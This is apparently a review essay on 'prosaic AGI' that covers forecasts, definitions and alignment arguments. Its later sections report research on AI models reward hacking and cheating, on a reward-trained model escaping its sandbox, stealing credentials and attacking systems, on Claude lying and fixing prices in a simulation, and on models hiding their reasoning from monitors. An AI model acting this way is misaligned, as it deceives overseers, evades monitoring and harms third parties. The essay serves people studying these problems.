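In the discussion of Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), a critic objected that developers could combine the two approaches. People learn less by imitation than language models do, but a brain-like system could have as much imitation training as its developers chose to give it. The new design might then improve gradually alongside language models instead of suddenly overtaking them. Byrnes thinks making a new design useful at all is most of the work, and that progress could be fast after that. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though it may take less time or more.

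### How soon a new paradigm might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the common inference that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long the next big idea would take.

Alexander's estimate relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, a simple form of the law gives the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next one as

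a / (a + t)

He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. The formula reproduces his estimates for a 25% and a 50% chance, and also gives the years for a 75% chance:

| Size of the advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

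Alexander emphasises the 25% chance, which is high enough to refute anybody who is sure that AGI is decades away. But the last column shows that the same rule gives a considerable chance of a very long wait. His own list of landmarks contains one, between the multi-layer network of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, the rule would have given even odds of another big advance by 1985. The actual wait was 34 years, and the rule would have put the chance of a wait that long at about 21%. The next big advance also may not be the one that AGI needs.

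Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the ideas researchers already had, and could immediately run the best one on an enormous amount of hardware. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time went on scaling up, which companies have now done. He therefore expects progress to resume where language models left off and continue at about the same rate. This assumes that one of the ideas works and that it suits the existing hardware.

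Alexander denies neither thesis. He thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, and he intends his argument about timing to hold even if AGI needs more than that. He reports that LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, which contradicts only the narrow thesis. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which contradicts both.

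The difference matters more for alignment than for Alexander's forecast. If a new paradigm arrived in 2030 and companies scaled it up within months, researchers would have very little time to study the kind of system they had to align.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, identifies three main points on which forecasters disagree: the limits of scaling and current architectures, how quickly AI's capabilities will grow, and how quickly it will transform the economy. The review doesn't endorse any forecast, so it leaves both theses open. It finds that different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

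Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The 2023 survey predates reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s.

### AI systems that might invent the missing methods

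In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

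The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord had pointed out that there was still very little evidence of AI asking profound questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such work, because a company mostly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and can measure whether it has found one. He cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because much of what it needed was already known.

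In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models still lack basic learning abilities, and he hasn't concluded that they are nearly AGI. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of his video editor. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as flexibly as people do.

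A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a system will exploit a badly chosen measure. Patel proposed several measures that don't depend on a particular design, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also suggested testing whether a model trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity. That would be hard to fake, but each run would require training a new model, so the test could hardly guide day-to-day research.

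He also described a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. The gains came mainly from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text, neither of which requires a new theory of intelligence. If this is typical, the broad thesis looks stronger, because existing methods have been improving through fairly ordinary work.

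Patel thinks current models lack something essential, so he doesn't hold the narrow thesis. He doesn't deny the broad one, but his forecast would fit it only if automated researchers reached AGI through many small improvements of this kind. If they found a deep new idea instead, the AGI would not be prosaic, even though prosaic systems had built it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about the speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

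Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep accelerating research with a fixed amount of computing power. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. Even an endless series of such doublings would take no more than two years. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the first three take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of the first case. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that once they do, weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear.

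Erdil's longer forecast doesn't contradict either thesis, because existing methods could still reach AGI in 2040 with much more computing power and many more experiments. He also thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online shop for video games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Christiano, who coined the term, now has one of the shortest forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Automated research weakens his 2016 argument that an early AGI would leave less time for new ideas, since AI systems might produce many years'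 worth of ideas in a single year.

### What to call the systems

While people argued about the limits of language models, it became less clear which systems were language models. In September 2024, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), Andrej Karpathy called it "a bit sad and confusing" that large language models "have little to do with language". They model sequences of tokens, and a token can represent a piece of text, part of an image or molecule, a sound or an action. Karpathy thought a better name would be "Autoregressive Transformers", where "autoregressive" means that a model predicts each token from the ones before it.

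Gato used this method mainly to predict the actions of RL agents. If Gato counts as a language model, then so does a much larger network trained almost entirely on video and robot data. Someone who expects language models to reach AGI may therefore have in mind a system that the narrow thesis does not cover.

RL and the software around a model cause a similar problem, because people can disagree about whether the resulting system is still a language model. In the replies to Alexander's essay, one reader agreed that language models have built-in limits but thought that current AI systems "are no longer LLMs". Someone else could agree with that reader about everything these systems can do, yet cite them as proof that language models have no such limits.

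In December 2025 Cole Wyeth complained in *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, that there was no good name for what AI companies were building. Wyeth thought "large language models" had fitted a couple of years earlier but no longer quite did. "Transformers" left out newer architectures such as Mamba, and "reasoning models" suggested systems for mathematics and programming more than agents. Wyeth also considered "prosaic AI systems", which seemed descriptive but too wordy.

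The user faul_sname suggested shortening this to "prosaic AI" and defined it as systems built by scaling up existing deep learning techniques, without new insights about architecture. In support, faul_sname quoted Christiano's essay and the AISafety.info entry. More than five years after GPT-3, this definition still didn't mention text, transformers or any particular training signal, so a scaled-up AlphaZero would have met it. But faul_sname was offering the term for a narrower use, because Wyeth wanted a name for the products of current AI companies, nearly all of which had begun as text predictors.

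faul_sname also pointed out a drawback, which is that every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Wyeth agreed, and didn't want to have to speak one day of "the models previously known as prosaic". Wyeth also disliked the word because it has no connection with how the systems work. faul_sname's solution was to attach a date, as in "2025!Prosaic AI", with the option of giving the time to a fraction of a second if there was a singularity.

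Kokotajlo proposed naming the systems by their abilities instead. He thought people should perhaps have used "AGI" for any AI that is general rather than narrow, and kept "superintelligence" for one that beats the best humans at everything. Claude and GPT-5 would then already be AGIs, and the debate about whether prosaic AGI is possible would be settled. But he thought it was probably too late to change the usage.

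Another user, DirectedEvolution, suggested "neuro-symbolic AI" for systems that combine neural networks with conventional programs. Wyeth thought the term described current systems rather well, but objected that Marcus and others use it for an alternative to those systems. DirectedEvolution then came up with "neuro-scaffold" and, at Wyeth's suggestion, wrote a short post explaining it.

A neuro-scaffold is a generative model surrounded by a program (the scaffold) that automatically turns the model's outputs into new prompts. A program that prompts a model for code, runs the code and sends the error messages back to the model qualifies, but a simple chatbot that shows each answer to the user and waits does not. DirectedEvolution wanted a name for the design alone, so that people could settle whether a system qualified by inspecting its software, without first agreeing on whether it could reason.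 DirectedEvolution also recommended dropping the term if technology changed and the term no longer fitted.

Readers liked the attempt to coin a term more than the term itself, "neuro-scaffold". One strongly supported the post because a shared name would be useful, but slightly preferred "neural scaffold". Others complained that a scaffold is a temporary structure, or that the phrase suggests a scaffold made of neurons, which it already means in biomedical engineering. Software developers were already saying "harness", and "agent" was even more common. One commenter predicted that "neuro-scaffold" wouldn't take off.

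## Which arguments were dropped or run together

The 2025 dispute over names did little harm by itself, but people also use the idea of prosaic AGI to revise forecasts, decide which dangers to expect and choose safety research. Their conclusions depend on which new ideas the definition rules out, and on whether they treat language models as the only existing method or as one of several.

### Four readings of "no new ideas"

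Christiano's condition can mean at least four things:

- No new insight: the builders discover nothing fundamental about how intelligence works.
- No new algorithm: they train the system with procedures that researchers already know.
- No new objective: training raises or lowers the same kind of number as before, such as the loss for predicting text.
- Only scale: they add compute, data and parameters and change nothing else.

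"Only scale" demands the most, since a developer who does nothing but scale has introduced no new insight, algorithm or objective. "No new insight" usually demands the least, because engineers often change an algorithm or an objective without learning anything deep. A developer can also change the objective and keep the algorithm, or the other way round. Here is how three steps in the history of language models compare, where "new" means new relative to the starting point:

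| Step | New insight? | New algorithm? | New objective? | Only scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | No | No | No | Nearly |
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | No | No, PPO already existed | Yes, a model of human judgement | No |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero | Probably not | A variant of PPO | Yes, answers that a program checks | No |

R1-Zero is good evidence that developers can make a large gain without a new insight, but not that they could have made the same gain by enlarging the base model, because they changed the objective. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell between 2023 and 2025, which counted against "only scale" but barely against "no new insight". If somebody built an AGI in 2033 after adding a new kind of memory, two new kinds of reward and a better optimiser, all found by trial and error, "no new insight" would be true of that system and the other three readings would be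 false.

Different readings matter to different people. A company deciding whether to spend $100 billion on chips needs to know about scale, while an alignment researcher who treats the system as a black box cares more about the objective.

One forum participant set an even stricter condition by defining AGI through its inner workings. On this view, people use the correct algorithm for general intelligence, and language models only approximate it, as the first terms of a Taylor series approximate a function. For instance, x − x³/6 matches sin x to three decimal places at x = 0.5, but at x = 4 it gives −6.7 instead of −0.76. The participant thought such an approximation might become capable enough to kill everyone and still not be an AGI. If AGI requires an algorithm that nobody yet understands, prosaic AGI is close to impossible by definition. But most people who argue about prosaic AGI want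 to know what a system could do, which can't be settled by a definition.

### How much a stall or a gain should change a forecast

Suppose someone gives the narrow thesis a probability of 25%, and another 25% to the possibility that existing methods can reach AGI but scaled text prediction can't. Their probability for the broad thesis is then 50%.

Pretraining then stalls, so that for two years new models hardly predict text any better. This would be surprising if the narrow thesis were true, and they give it a probability of 0.1 in that case. If the narrow thesis is false, they put the probability of a stall at 0.6, whether or not another existing method could succeed. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each possibility is proportional to its old probability times the probability of a stall:

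- narrow thesis true: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025
- only the broad thesis true: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- both false: 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30

These add up to 0.475. Dividing by that total gives about 5% for the narrow thesis and 37% (5% + 32%) for the broad one.

A reader who takes "prosaic AGI" to mean a scaled language model sees only two possibilities, each with a probability of 50%, and applies the 0.1 to the whole broad thesis. The probability of the broad thesis then falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. This is a drop of 36 points, when the stall justified a drop of only 13.

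The example slightly favors the other routes, because many of them now start from a pretrained language model and a stall would hurt them too. If the probability of a stall is only 0.4 when the broad thesis alone is true, the probability of the broad thesis falls to 29%, which is still twice the confused reader's figure.

The reverse error is to see a language model improve through reinforcement learning (RL) and give text prediction the credit. Suppose a longer round of RL makes models much better at mathematics. Our forecaster had given this a probability of 0.5 if the narrow thesis is true, 0.8 if only the broad one is, and 0.4 if both are false. Somebody who hears only that language models have improved might treat the news like a success for pretraining, with a probability of 0.8 if the narrow thesis is true and 0.4 otherwise. The results, in per cent, are as follows:

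| | Before | After a stall | Stall, theses equated | After a gain from RL | Gain credited to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow thesis | 25 | 5 | – | 24 | 40 |
| Broad thesis | 50 | 37 | 14 | 62 | 60 |
| Both false | 50 | 63 | 86 | 38 | 40 |

The person who credits prediction ends up with nearly the right figure for the broad thesis, so the mistake is easy to miss. It shows only in their figure for the narrow thesis, which has risen to 40% on evidence that should have left it almost unchanged.

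Both errors were easy to make from 2023 to 2025, because pretraining loss barely changed while reasoning models improved quickly. It's hard to tell how many people made them, because writers rarely give separate probabilities for the two theses.

### Arguments about agents, applied to text predictors

Before GPT-3, most arguments about dangerous AI concerned systems that act to achieve a goal, and reinforcement learning agents were the natural example. One of these, instrumental convergence, is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid shutdown, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.

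Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher known as janus who was then working at that AI safety company, questioned whether such reasoning applies to GPT. It starts from the possibility that self-supervised learning, in which the data supply their own answers, "may create AGI or its foundation". This is close to the narrow thesis. Janus asked what such an AGI would be like and concluded that the usual categories didn't fit. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recalls that writers in the 2010s had argued at length about which design was safest, comparing options such as agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands and oracles that answer questions. Janus thought GPT was none of these.

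An RL agent's actions change its situation, so training favours actions that lead to situations where reward is plentiful. In pretraining, the network only predicts a finished document. If it could choose the text, it would do best to write "ha" over and over, since it could give each new "ha" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of only 0.01. But its predictions don't alter the document, so training doesn't favour making the world easier to predict.

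Janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics, which govern a universe with people in it but don't have those people's goals. GPT can continue a story about a smuggler carefully planning a journey, and then one about the officer trying to catch him, but the goals in each story belong to the characters. The network's skill limits how clever a character can be, though a skilled network can also simulate a foolish one.

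If this is right, instrumental convergence gives no direct reason to expect GPT to resist a new prompt or the end of a scene. Janus did not conclude that GPT was safe, since a simulated character can plan and deceive, and its words have the same effects as an agent's if somebody connects them to a computer. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* is more hopeful about agents built on language models. One danger it discusses is reward misspecification, in which designers fail to define a reward that matches what they want. People can tell a language agent its goal in words, which avoids some of that difficulty.

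Yudkowsky objected that GPT is a predictor, not an imitator. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer of the entry for 8,633 only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network that predicts the 89 has to factor the number, which is harder. Predicting text can therefore require abilities that its writers lacked. This also counts against the old assumption that a system that learns from people cannot surpass them, though networks may not reach a very low loss in practice.

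Janus also cited Decision Transformer, a network that supposedly matched the best RL methods after learning only from recordings of random behaviour. A researcher replied that the Decision Transformer paper had shown this only on a toy problem. In the researcher's own tests with simulated robots, the network performed only 4% as well when trained on random recordings as when trained on expert ones.

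Other readers argued that a training objective doesn't determine what happens inside a network, so whether GPT is a simulator is an empirical question. Christiano had suggested in 2016 that a very advanced imitator might be dangerous, although he thought the argument was only possibly correct for the systems people would end up building.

The more practical objection was that companies don't sell pure text predictors. One reader wondered why the essay had so little about models trained further on human feedback. Whether the simulator picture fits these models depends largely on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. With β = 1, the ideal result of RL is the same as giving the predictor one more piece of evidence, much as a good prompt does, so the picture still holds. A reply noted that Anthropic had used a β of about 0.001. Suppose the original model gives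 one response a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the reward model scores the rarer response higher by just 0.01. The rarer response's ideal probability stays at about 1% with β = 1 but rises to 99.6% with β = 0.001. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but a small difference in reward can still outweigh much of what the network learned from text.

Reasoning models depart further from the simulator picture. RL reinforces a token early in a solution because of a result thousands of tokens later, which janus found pretraining does not do. The old arguments about agents therefore apply again, at least to whatever RL has added.

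How much later training has added to pretraining is in dispute. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop janus's idea for current chatbots. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One piece of evidence is that models trained to put security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had shown them what sort of character they were playing. The same examples did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code.

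Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character explains everything a chatbot does. Networks that learned chess and Go from random weights had no human characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can evidently produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then be pursuing a goal that none of its characters has.

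One reason given for expecting the Assistant to explain most behaviour is that later training teaches a model little new. This fairly described InstructGPT, but it is a weaker reason for models trained with far more RL.

### The return of the measured reward

Christiano's 2016 worry about training AI on easily calculated rewards hardly applied to GPT-3, which wasn't trained on a reward. The worry became relevant again with reasoning models. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the models of late 2024 were the last generation before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became standard.

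*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for MIRI, surveys the results. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at a task. The rate was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added to the prompt, and it was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies that Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

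In these cases, models got reward in ways nobody intended. Whether models also *try* to get reward is a separate question, and Christiano had conceded to a reader that RL need not make them do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether they do, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its RL training. None of these versions had received safety training.

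They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy read the reverse. Each then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise when it believes they prefer honesty, whatever the grader rewards. The researchers put the claims into training documents because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt, or recognise that it was taking a test. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

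| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose during RL on average across 14 programming tests, though the amount varied by test. These results come from one model before its safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 did this. But for this model, Christiano conceded too much, because RL had made its behaviour depend on what it believed about the grader.

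In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) explored how far such a tendency can go by training a large Anthropic model with RL on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model behaved well wherever it had no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

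The 2016 argument has returned only in part. Christiano's profit-maximising organisation would steadily gain power, whereas this model's goals did not extend beyond the task. Marks and colleagues mention the closest parallel to his example, a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. However, Claude's goal came from an instruction rather than from a reward for profit.

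The remedies also depend partly on these models having started as text predictors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an earlier study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat in the study also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. This makes sense if training selects a character, because somebody who takes a permitted shortcut isn't dishonest. Such permission would have made no difference to AlphaZero, which takes in board positions and has no concept of permission. Understanding these models seems to require both the argument about reward, which explains the problem,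 and the argument about characters, which explains the remedy.

The 2016 worry was also about work that nobody can score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that aim to appear successful and barely seem to try when a task is very hard to check, as with conceptual writing. This is one person's experience, and the essay suggests that the lack of effort has partly separate causes. Still, the behavior is roughly what one would expect from training that mostly rewards what a program can verify.

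### Written reasoning as a test of design-independent safety work

Christiano argued for starting alignment research early on the grounds that it depended only weakly on unknown design details. His own method of learning a reward from human comparisons supports this argument, because it needs only outputs that a person can compare, whether from a simulated robot or a language model.

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, for signs of cheating. Nobody could have developed this method on AlphaZero, because its search contains no sentences. The method depends on developers' choice to build models that reason in writing, and they could lose it by choosing a different design.

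Monitoring models' reasoning already works, though imperfectly. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that reasoning models don't always state what led them to an answer. In October it found that monitors which read both the reasoning and the outputs could stop the models of the time from pursuing malicious tasks undetected. Rogero notes that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and go on cheating. By contrast, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), according to its subtitle, sets out a training objective meant to make reasoning easier to monitor.

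Christiano thought architecture was the detail most likely to matter. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without producing more text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied whether this makes a model's written reasoning less informative in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. OpenAI had reported that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. Some people suspected a looped design, while others thought a more capable model needs to write down less of its reasoning.

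In five of their eight tasks, the researchers gave a model the right answer, presented as the user's guess, and checked whether its reasoning admitted to using it. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. Then at least (80 − 20) / 80, or 75%, of its correct answers with the hint depend on the hint. If a monitor detects that dependence in 60% of the correct answers, the score is 60 / 75, or 80%. The researchers also told the models to conceal the hint. For a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores under that instruction fell on three tasks when they doubled the number of loops:

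| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. All the models in the main experiment were small and came from one family, so the result provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

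*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of their later training. This is encouraging for monitoring, but a model can follow every step it writes and still omit the hint that made it choose those steps.

Christiano's claim therefore holds up well for research that treats a system as a black box with outputs and a score, and less well for methods that examine its internal workings. A developer who relies on a method of the second kind has to test it again whenever the design or the training changes. Some of the most useful approaches may not be available until the design is known, though this doesn't refute his case for starting early, which was about finding any workable approach.

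### Why a forecast needs two dates

"Existing methods are enough for AGI" is a different claim each year, because the stock of methods keeps growing. Suppose somebody builds an AGI in 2031 using a training algorithm first published in 2028. The claim would then be false if made in 2026 and true if made in 2029. Without a date, it is almost bound to come true, since most of the methods behind any machine exist shortly before somebody builds it.

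When people don't specify which year's methods they mean, it is also hard to tell whether they have changed their minds. Someone in 2026 might give a probability of 15% that the methods of 2016 are enough for AGI and 45% that those of 2026 are. These figures are consistent because the later methods include the earlier ones. The same person could have put the probability of prosaic AGI at 15% in 2016 and 45% in 2026 without changing their view, because the list of methods had grown. To someone who saw only those two figures, they would seem to have become three times as confident.

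Even with a date attached, the phrase "existing methods" is ambiguous. Researchers had published work on RL with checkable answers before the end of 2024, but it was not yet a standard part of training. A forecaster who referred to "existing methods" that summer might or might not have meant to include it. Companies now keep many of their algorithms secret, so a method can exist for a year or more before outsiders hear of it. If AI systems start to produce new algorithms every few weeks, as some forecasters expect, which methods count as existing will depend on the month as well as the year.

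A forecast of prosaic AGI that people can check needs a cutoff date for the methods and a deadline for the AGI. For example, it might give the probability that somebody will build an AGI by the end of 2035 using only algorithms and objectives published by December 2026. The forecast in Christiano's 2016 essay came fairly close. The essay's publication set the cutoff for the methods, and his window of 10 to 20 years for the AGI opened in November 2026. The transformer appeared about seven months after the essay. It was a new architecture but arguably not a new insight into intelligence, so whether an AGI built on today's language models would fulfil the forecast depends on how one reads "no new ideas".
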